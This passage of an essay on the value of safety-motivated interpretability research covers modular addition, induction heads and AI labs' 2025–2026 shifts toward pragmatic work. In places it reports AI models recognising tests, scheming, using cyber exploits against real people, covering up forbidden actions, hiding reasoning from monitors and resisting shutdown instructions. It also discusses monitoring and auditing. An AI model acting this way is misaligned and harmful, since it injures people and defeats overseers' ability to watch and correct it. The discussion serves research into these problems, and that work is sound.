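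*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and pizza methods are versions of a more general one. The paper compares this general method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of likely numbers, and the right answer is the one the groups agree on. McCracken and colleagues predicted that the number of frequencies would grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler ones.

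How well the explanation holds across models therefore depends on how much detail it includes. The clock describes some networks exactly, while the more general account covers many more but leaves out how each one does the calculation. There is reason to be cautious about the general account, because researchers had already proposed a common method for modular addition and combining permutations, and later work on permutations found that networks used a different method.

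Other researchers have built on the original finding. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) finds the same trigonometric method in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the theory to sums of more than two numbers. But all this work concerns tiny networks. The theorist Mikhail Belkin, quoted in Quanta Magazine, calls modular arithmetic "a drop in the ocean" of what networks now do.

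### Induction heads and new designs

Findings have also moved from safety-motivated research to people building more capable models. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, which help a model repeat sequences from earlier in a text. Suppose a text mentions someone called Varga, which the model splits into "Var" and "ga", and "Var" has just appeared again. One attention head has already recorded at "ga" that the previous token was "Var". A second head, the induction head, looks for tokens that followed "Var", finds "ga" and makes the model more likely to write it. This can work even if the name never appeared in training.

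Transformers are good at such lookups because they can return to every earlier token, but this takes a lot of computation in long texts. State space models need less because they keep a running summary of fixed size, but it is harder to recover one particular name from that summary. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) credits the discovery of induction heads with improving these models, and names H3 and BASED as examples. Hyena's designers said they had evaluated it, another alternative to standard attention, on "mechanistic interpretability benchmarks".

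This is strong evidence that the finding was used outside safety research, because people designing more efficient models didn't need to share Anthropic's safety aim. It doesn't show that they would have failed without knowing about induction heads, since anyone who compared the designs on copying tasks might have noticed the same weakness. Potts also gives examples of useful interpretability research that owed nothing to the recent safety movement. In 2013, for example, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a method for explaining image classifiers to find a better one.

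Theorists have also drawn on interpretability research. Simon and colleagues credit it with prompting mathematical work on how induction heads form and why networks use trigonometry for arithmetic. They hope theory will show when common assumptions in interpretability, such as that features are directions, are true, but much of that work remains to be done.

### What citations show

Marius Mosbach and colleagues (2024) studied the influence of interpretability research on the wider field of natural language processing by analysing citations and surveying researchers. They found that researchers outside interpretability often cited its work and considered it important. However, the most influential papers from outside interpretability tended to cite its findings without being driven by them.

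The study provides little evidence about safety motives, because it covered interpretability in general, much of which had no safety aim. Any such count also depends on where researchers draw the boundaries of the field. *Mechanistic?* (2024) quotes the founder of OpenAI's interpretability team, who used the word "mechanistic" partly to distinguish the team's work from saliency maps. Counting the two together would credit safety-motivated research with much older work, while counting them separately might miss ideas that both had used.

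### Earlier and independent discoveries

Some findings from safety-motivated research had close counterparts elsewhere, which makes it harder to attribute them to the safety aim. One of the three claims in *Zoom In* was that similar features form in different networks. Yixuan Li and colleagues had reported similar individual neurons in separately trained networks five years earlier, in 2015. Research with no particular safety aim has since found similar representations in networks with different designs, and even between image models and text models, although the degree of similarity depends on how researchers measure it.

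Modular addition is an even closer match. In 2023, the year that Nanda and colleagues published their explanation, Andrey Gromov independently constructed a solution in which each neuron follows a wave of a single frequency. Somebody would therefore probably have found the trigonometric method without a safety motive. The safety motive deserves more credit for showing what a trained transformer was doing and how its method developed, which Nanda and colleagues did, because Gromov studied an idealised network.

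### The capabilities objection

Some safety advocates think findings about how networks work may do more harm than good. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* compares interpretability researchers to scientists on the Apollo programme, whose work on landing rockets on the Moon was also useful for hitting Soviet cities. A company that can see inside its models may notice where they are inefficient and build more capable ones sooner. The essay cites the Hyena architecture as an example and suggests that commercial incentives steer idealistic researchers towards interpretability.

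One reply is that nobody can reliably predict the effects of general knowledge. A finding that holds for many networks will probably help people who want to control them as well as people who want to improve them. Another reply is that the effect on capabilities may be small, since most progress has come from trial and error. But this also weakens the case for the research, because findings that rarely help developers may rarely help safety researchers either. Potts wrote in 2025 that he still had no success story in which interpretability played a meaningful part in making a model safer.

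The objection is strongest for findings that improve a model's design directly, such as induction heads, and weaker for findings about one model's faults. It also assumes that safety research can produce real insight into networks, since without that insight the research would have little to offer people building more capable networks.

### What a fair comparison would need

| Work | Aim | Setting | Release deadline | Planning |
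|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | To predict how models improve with scale | Mainly OpenAI | None known | They fitted the laws to measurements |
| Yang and colleagues | To find training settings that work at any width | Microsoft and OpenAI | None known | They derived the rules, then tested them |
| Power and colleagues | To study how networks generalise | Mainly OpenAI | None mentioned | An accident, by later accounts |
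| Nanda and colleagues | To explain sudden changes in training, partly for safety | Independent researchers and Berkeley | None mentioned | They planned a study of a known effect |
| Zhong and colleagues | To test whether networks rediscover known methods | MIT | None mentioned | They followed up an earlier explanation |
| McCracken and colleagues | To find what different explanations have in common | Universities and Google DeepMind | None mentioned | They tested a general hypothesis |

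These cases can't show which aim is more productive, because nobody counted the projects that failed or the people and money behind each kind of research. The studies that traced the origins of weapons and other inventions have the same limitation. Comparing university theorists who have only small networks with company researchers who have the newest models would partly measure the value of access to those models. The two groups also ask different questions, and it is hard to compare a law that predicts average loss with an explanation of how one network does addition.

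Researchers are also hard to separate by motive. MIT Technology Review reports that many who work on the theory of deep learning are motivated by safety. One of them, Boaz Barak, studied why larger models sometimes get worse before they get better, and later joined an OpenAI team working on the control of superintelligent AI.

A funder could get closer to a fair test by recruiting researchers with similar records and giving them the same money, time and models. It would randomly assign half to a programme with a safety goal and let the other half choose their own questions. Several years later, judges who didn't know which programme had produced each finding would apply the four tests and count the failed projects too. The experiment would still measure only the effect of being given a safety goal, which may differ from the effect of already caring about safety.

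## What research teams do and argue under deployment pressure

Between December 2025 and December 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both announced that fully explaining neural networks was no longer their main goal. Both companies release models, so the announcements are unusually direct evidence on whether practical work crowds out basic research. But the teams faced different pressures, and only Anthropic's came mainly from models already in use.

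### Google DeepMind's two-week check

Nanda, Engels and colleagues gave two main reasons for the change at Google DeepMind. AI had advanced so quickly that problems researchers had long theorised about, such as models recognising when they are being tested, now occurred in real models. The field's record had also disappointed them. Interpretability had produced useful results from very incomplete understanding, while near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far off.

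The team now starts a focused project by choosing a problem that matters for future AI, such as catching a model scheming against its developers, and a proxy task to measure progress. An exploratory project can start from curiosity but runs only for a fixed period. The team looks for a good sign within two weeks that an idea is working, and drops the idea if it finds none. At the end of the period, researchers try to show that what they learned helps with a proxy task, which they can choose after exploring. If they can't, the team advises extending the period at most once.

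The rule is flexible. Correctly predicting what an intervention will do to a model can count as a proxy task, as long as what is being explained has some bearing on safety. Researchers can also use the two-week mark to decide whether to continue, and the team accepts that some areas, such as designing new kinds of network, need longer. Researchers can pass such a review by having further ideas, so it is less restrictive than the strict cut-off in the earlier example of time limits.

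The team stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering and stopped treating better reconstruction by sparse autoencoders as progress. It still does curiosity-driven work within these limits and develops new methods where standard ones fail. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do.

A less prominent change may affect basic research more. Projects on toy models, or on small language models such as GPT-2 Small, now need a more convincing link to safety than projects on current models do. The original studies of superposition and modular addition used tiny networks. Both had a safety aim, so they might have met the new standard, but the standard still gives researchers a reason to avoid projects on such small models.

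Nanda, Engels and colleagues deny that they changed direction to prove themselves useful to Google, and say they have a lot of autonomy. Employees probably wouldn't say otherwise in public, but the denial is plausible because researchers outside AI companies had made similar arguments. The team felt urgency because it thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, might arrive fairly soon. Such a forecast can shorten research projects as much as a product launch can, but it isn't deployment pressure.

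The team's favourite example was the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that the field's pursuit of near-complete understanding had been basically useless for that audit. He said that subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another had worked instead.

The contrast is too sharp. Some of the steering directions in that audit did come from pairs of prompts, but the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to identify what had changed during training. Steering also relies on the linear representation hypothesis, a general claim about networks. A quick practical method can seem independent of basic research because the research behind it is already familiar.

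### Anthropic's turn towards incidents and monitoring

Anthropic made its announcement a year later, on 3 December 2026. One reason Lindsey gives is that models are becoming harder to monitor from the outside. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, people who want to catch misbehaviour will have to examine activations.

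Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems had misbehaved outside of tests, using cyber exploits against real people and systems and trying to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Anthropic needed to find the causes and explain them to the public. Lindsey's team worked heavily on these investigations, which often depend on knowing what a model was representing when it acted.

This is deployment pressure because research teams don't choose when incidents happen. It also fits Stokes and Rosenberg's argument that practical problems raise basic questions. Asking why a model covered up an action can lead to a general account of how models represent rules and rule-breaking. But an investigation can also find only one faulty dataset, as happened when Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in other languages.

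Anthropic's team reduced its emphasis on breaking networks down into components and describing how those components interact. It continued its basic research on model cognition and on how training generalises, and started new work that describes cognition at different levels of abstraction.

The team's output suggests a gradual change. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic published preliminary notes on which features will steer a model (May) and on a new kind of sparse autoencoder from its fellowship programme (June). The team's page also lists recent studies of the global workspace and of how emotion concepts work in a language model. The team therefore published some of its most general claims in the same year that its priorities moved towards immediate use.

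That could mean that Anthropic protects basic research well, or that the papers came from projects that began before the change. The team's papers from 2027 and 2028 will be a better test.

The two teams also differ in how they use practical tasks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues report that Lindsey's group, which then had five people, would take an interesting question or a strange behaviour and try many methods until it understood what was going on. The group used objective tasks mainly as a final check and was wary of focusing on them too early. The DeepMind team considers the group unusually successful at this work and accepts that it has good reasons to follow fewer rules. So the DeepMind team's limits are partly advice for researchers whose judgement is less proven.

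### OpenAI and Goodfire

Deployment pressure on a company doesn't always reach its researchers. OpenAI was releasing models to the public when its interpretability team published small circuits from specially trained sparse models in November 2025. Early the next month, Leo Gao, a member of that team, argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that fully understanding networks was still a goal worth pursuing. He hoped for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, which would help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2, though neither model would help much with a product launch.

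Gao was giving his own opinion, not the team's. The research also predates the 2026 incidents, so it can't show whether OpenAI has protected this kind of work since then.

Goodfire differs in that interpretability is its main business. Its *on optimism for interpretability* describes a new science that will produce discoveries in expected and unexpected ways. The company also wants tools to find problems in a model, trace them to their causes and fix them with precise edits.

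In February 2026 Goodfire announced that it had raised money at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The amount was $150 million according to the text of SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), despite the headline. The money is for research, partnerships and the next version of Goodfire's main product. Goodfire also applies interpretability to scientific models, and says that it found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by studying a model that Prima Mente built. Because that finding is about a disease, we learn less from it about neural networks in general.

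Cammarata's essay is better evidence that a commercial company can support basic research. According to Hyperdimensional, Cammarata had earlier left interpretability, pessimistic about its future. At Goodfire he spent many months studying neurons and circuits, and the company published a conclusion that challenged years of work by the rest of the field. The Hindsight teams found a similar pattern in weapons research, where people with disputed ideas moved elsewhere and found new funding.

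Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes Dean W. Ball of OpenAI, who called the essay a victory for the dogged pursuit of understanding. We can't tell from one success how often such persistence works. Goodfire also had a commercial reason to publish, since it sells ways to understand networks and the claim that they are easy to understand is good publicity.

| Team | Aim | Source of time pressure | Basic research it did or kept |
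|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | To help AGI go well | A forecast that AGI may come soon | Exploration with a check after about two weeks |
| Anthropic | To affect safety at once or within 6 to 18 months | Incidents, and models that are harder to monitor | Model cognition and generalisation |
| OpenAI | To understand networks fully, in Gao's view | None mentioned | Circuits in sparse models |
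| Goodfire | To understand, debug and design models | None mentioned for Cammarata's essay | Neurons and circuits in image and language models |

### Staff, secrecy and who else does the work

Anthropic has moved people from model development to practical safety work. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that the company delayed pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The first group came mainly from the teams that train models and run them for users. Nothing in the report suggests that people were moved from basic interpretability research.

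Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, so Lindsey's announcement is better evidence of how incidents affect research. The transfers could still affect research indirectly, because a much larger group working on monitoring and safeguards will have more practical questions for a small interpretability team.

Secrecy may become a greater constraint than staffing. Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. Mathur does not say that this includes interpretability. But a finding about how networks work can help people design better ones, as happened with induction heads, and a company has the most reason to keep such findings secret, as Nelson and Arrow's theory also predicts.

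One commenter on Gao's essay welcomed OpenAI and Google DeepMind taking different approaches, as long as both kept publishing. If a team keeps its results secret, other researchers can't build on them, so dividing the work between companies does little for the field.

Other groups may pursue the research that company teams set aside. *PIRAMID Progress and Plans* describes a small organisation that does fundamental research, including learning theory, and was still looking for collaborators and supporters. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, an essay from the Iliad Fellowship, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) asks what a circuit is and how training could produce one, and argues that researchers can't say how circuits compete or survive during training until they can say where one circuit ends and another begins. A company team with a list of incidents to investigate would have little reason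 to spend months on that question.

These efforts look small beside Goodfire's $150 million. Under Nelson and Arrow's argument, governments and charities would be the natural funders of such work, because its benefits are hard to sell. Public money helped pay for the MIT research on adversarial examples, and a UK government institute took part in the study of AI text in pre-training. But neither example shows how much public or philanthropic money goes to basic research overall, or whether the amount rises when a company team changes direction.

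Researchers also move between these organisations. Josh Engels worked on tests of sparse autoencoders at MIT, and Bilal Chughtai worked on the field's list of open problems with Sharkey and colleagues while at the safety organisation Apollo Research. By December 2025, both were among the eight signatories of the DeepMind announcement. Two cases don't establish a trend, but such moves could make it harder for outside groups to fill a gap, though they may also give researchers access to better models.

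### Whether the field has too much curiosity

Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept that undirected exploration might produce the most important discoveries, and want part of the field to continue it. Their argument is about what the next researcher should work on. Many researchers find curiosity-driven work most appealing, so Nanda and colleagues expect the field to do more of it than its value justifies.

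They admit that it is hard to tell how many people do each kind of work, and the available counts don't clearly support their view. For *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 617 papers on explaining AI models, published at three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. About 76% demonstrated or discussed a concrete practical impact.

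These figures suggest that researchers in the field mainly invent methods, which is different from trying to understand how networks work. Only 19% of the papers were about mechanistic interpretability, so the overall figures may not describe that part of the field. The classifications are also approximate. The model agreed with the researchers on 22 of the 25 answers they checked, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%.

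A count of company papers by topic is even less decisive, because it doesn't show whether the research seeks general understanding. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) lists 19 papers on mechanistic interpretability and gives practical reasons for doing such work. It could help people decide whether a model is safe to release, or provide guarantees that regulators might require. But a paper with a practical justification can still seek general understanding.

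Even an accurate count of researchers would not settle the argument, because the best division also depends on how valuable each kind of research is. Suppose that 70 researchers follow their curiosity and 30 do practical work, and that the value of each kind of research grows with the square root of the number of people doing it. If both kinds are equally valuable, moving one person to practical work gains √31 − √30, or about 0.09, and loses √70 − √69, or about 0.06, so the move is worthwhile. If curiosity-driven research is twice as valuable, the loss rises to 0.12 and the move is a mistake. The best division is 50 to 50 in the first case, and 80 curiosity-driven researchers to 20 practical ones in the second.

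Such advice can also go out of date. In the example's first case, it stops being right once 20 people have followed it. Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction since the DeepMind announcement, so the next researcher may face a different balance from the one in December 2025. Barez and colleagues describe dividing resources between approaches as an open, non-technical challenge. That seems right, because the answer depends on how much people value results now compared with possible discoveries later.

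Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to how the DeepMind team chooses projects. He thinks that asking how each project will have an impact, and whether it will pay off within ten years, steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. Ngo later added that most of his criticism was aimed at other parts of AI safety, where he thinks researchers have given up on solving the main problem.

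One reply was that most progress comes from small improvements, so someone who thinks they can greatly reduce the risk should usually work on them. Another was that curiosity had helped to create dangerous AI in the first place. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, and that deep learning researchers put this aside in favour of scores that were easier to measure. He conceded that such a history is easy to construct after the fact.

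Carnot wanted better steam engines and Pasteur wanted to help distillers, and both made general discoveries, so the historical examples don't all support Ngo's objection. Both men knew why their questions mattered, but they could not have known what the answers would lead to. The objection is therefore stronger against requiring researchers to predict their results than against starting from a practical problem.

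Bau answered Nanda at a workshop with another example, from the history of the telescope (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025). By around 1600, Venetian glassmakers had learned to make lenses for spectacles, which were enormously useful. Spectacle lenses led to the spyglass, and Galileo improved it enough to show Venetian senators ships still far out at sea. He then pointed it at the sky, with no practical reason to do so, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau wants interpretability researchers to likewise use their tools to ask what thinking is.

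A reader pointed out that Galileo was already interested in whether the Earth moved around the Sun and hoped the telescope might help him find out, so his curiosity wasn't idle. Bau agreed that some questions are more important than others and revised his account. The revised example partly supports both sides, because practical work produced the telescope, while a question with no practical use led Galileo to look in a new direction.

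Bau doesn't rank this kind of science first either. He thinks the most important interpretability research would help people learn from AI and keep understanding the world. Potts is more worried about giving advice at all. He has seen his field change direction several times and fears steering people away from topics that turn out to matter. He prefers to examine the claims one by one.

### Whether understanding outlasts a quick fix

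Gao's main argument for fully understanding networks is that future AI will probably be very different from today's models. A developer who removes bad behaviour without knowing why the fix works won't know when it might stop working. Someone who understands the fix has a better chance of keeping it working in a new model, or at least of foreseeing that it will fail.

Gao also thinks understanding saves work. Programmers can look for an error by making a program print a few values at a time, but each attempt reveals very little and may mislead them. A debugger, which lets them inspect the program while it runs, can show at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao hopes interpretability will do the same when a model's behaviour fits more than one explanation, such as when it might be scheming.

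One critic replied that full understanding is impossible because a model learns more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Even answering one question completely would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could change the answer. Approximate answers are also hard to trust, because other parts of a network can take over when researchers switch one off. If Gao would settle for a partial understanding that is more reliable than the alternatives, the critic saw little reason to call his approach ambitious rather than pragmatic.

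The same critic liked most of the research Gao was defending and thought much of it was more likely to apply to future models. The critic and Gao mainly disagreed about the goal, and that disagreement may have little effect on which experiments people run.

Past findings only partly support Gao. The rules for choosing training settings carried over to larger networks, and people designing new kinds of models found induction heads useful. But the clock explanation of modular addition didn't hold even for some very similar networks, so understanding one network in detail doesn't guarantee that the knowledge will apply to another.

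Predicting which knowledge will last is also hard. Nanda, Engels and colleagues suggested that people who expect AGI to be very different from current models could study topics that had stayed relevant for years across many model designs, such as superposition. Less than a year later, Cammarata argued that the field had misread the main evidence for superposition.

A supporter of Gao's argued that if developers train a model whenever a monitor detects something bad, the model may learn to hide it from the monitor, whereas a good explanation could let them correct the cause. The supporter was judging research by whether it could produce results after ten years of effort, possibly with a lot of help from AI, while Lindsey's team is aiming for effects within 18 months. People who agree about the value of understanding can still choose different projects because they disagree about how much time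 is left.

### Judging research by what it enables

A team that judges its work by practical results also needs a standard for those results. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging a finding by the decisions people would not have made without it. Those decisions must serve an aim outside interpretability, such as improving a model or making it safer. A finding rates higher if it recommends a precise action, and higher still if someone has tested that action.

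They think academic incentives currently work against this. A paper on a new method can get into a conference without showing any use for it, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was not actionable enough. The usual worry about companies is the opposite, that their researchers may neglect work with no immediate use.

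Some of their criteria would help basic science too. They want a method to beat simple baselines and work across settings and random seeds, which overlaps with two of the four tests. An explanation that predicts the effect of a change to a model is also more likely to describe the model rather than an artefact of the analysis.

Orgad and colleagues' own examples show how hard it is to apply the standard early. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described the MLP blocks in a transformer as a kind of memory that matches patterns in a text to stored information. The paper recommended no particular action, so it would have scored low. But it led other researchers to methods for finding and changing facts inside a model, some of which score high. Orgad and colleagues say that such exploratory work is essential and that not all research has to be useful immediately. A funder who used their criteria as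 a checklist for new proposals might still reject such work.

Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, worries that practical measures will gradually replace the question of what researchers have learned. Methods that use a model's internals take extra work, but they have to compete with easier methods that only look at its answers. The projects that survive will be those that win this comparison, whether or not researchers learned anything from them. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, people would put their effort into the task that gets measured.

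Yogesh gives the example of the natural language autoencoder, whose score improved with training while its false claims did not become rarer. But the researchers checked for this and reported it, which they would have had no reason to do if they had cared only about the score.

The DeepMind team argues that a good proxy task can measure understanding itself, as in the exercise where researchers had to find a model's hidden goal. The team also warns that optimising too hard for a proxy will defeat its purpose. For example, a lie detector could score perfectly by catching only models that openly write that they are about to lie. Whether such warnings are enough will depend on what managers reward when a higher score doesn't reflect better understanding.

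Moshkovitz and colleagues think research on explaining AI has produced too many methods before deciding what an explanation is for, and they want the field to settle definitions and standards first. They also surveyed 34 people who had used such methods. Eighteen had chosen a method partly because it was easy to use, and only 10 because rigorous research supported it. Eight had either not checked whether the explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were. Even so, 15 said the methods had helped significantly. The sample is small, but it suggests that people can find a method useful with little idea of whether its explanations are true.

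Deep learning advanced through trial and error long before it had a theory, and one could object that explanation methods can do the same. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that anyone could see whether deep learning's predictions improved, whereas explanation methods have no such clear signal of progress. Nanda, Engels and colleagues identify almost the same problem but recommend proxy tasks to solve it. The two remedies are compatible, since a proxy task is useful only if researchers know what success would mean.

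Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly object to methods presented as giving doctors, developers or other users useful explanations. They exempt research on a model's internals meant to advance the science of deep learning, so their paper is not an argument against Gao's or Cammarata's work.

### Combining the two aims

*Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety* applies Stokes's idea to the dispute between pragmatic and ambitious researchers. The 2026 conference paper recommends use-inspired basic research to both sides, with the aim of finding solutions that work beyond the original case and have known limits. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* makes a similar proposal, arguing that industry's short time horizons and the expectation of powerful AI soon are giving applied science more influence over the field.

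The shutdown experiments show what the proposal would add. Google DeepMind's team stopped investigating once clearer instructions had made Gemini 2.5 Pro comply, but stricter instructions did not help with Grok 4 in Palisade's tests. Researchers doing use-inspired work would next try to find out which instructions work for which models. The answer would help developers and might also reveal how models weigh conflicting goals.

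That next step takes time after the immediate problem seems to be over. A university group may find it easy to continue, but it can't examine the internals of a closed model. A company team has the access, but it may have another incident to investigate. The committee warned in 1945 that applied research drives out pure research, but it thought deliberate policies could prevent this. For a team like Lindsey's, such a policy would have to protect time to keep studying a question after the incident that raised it is closed.
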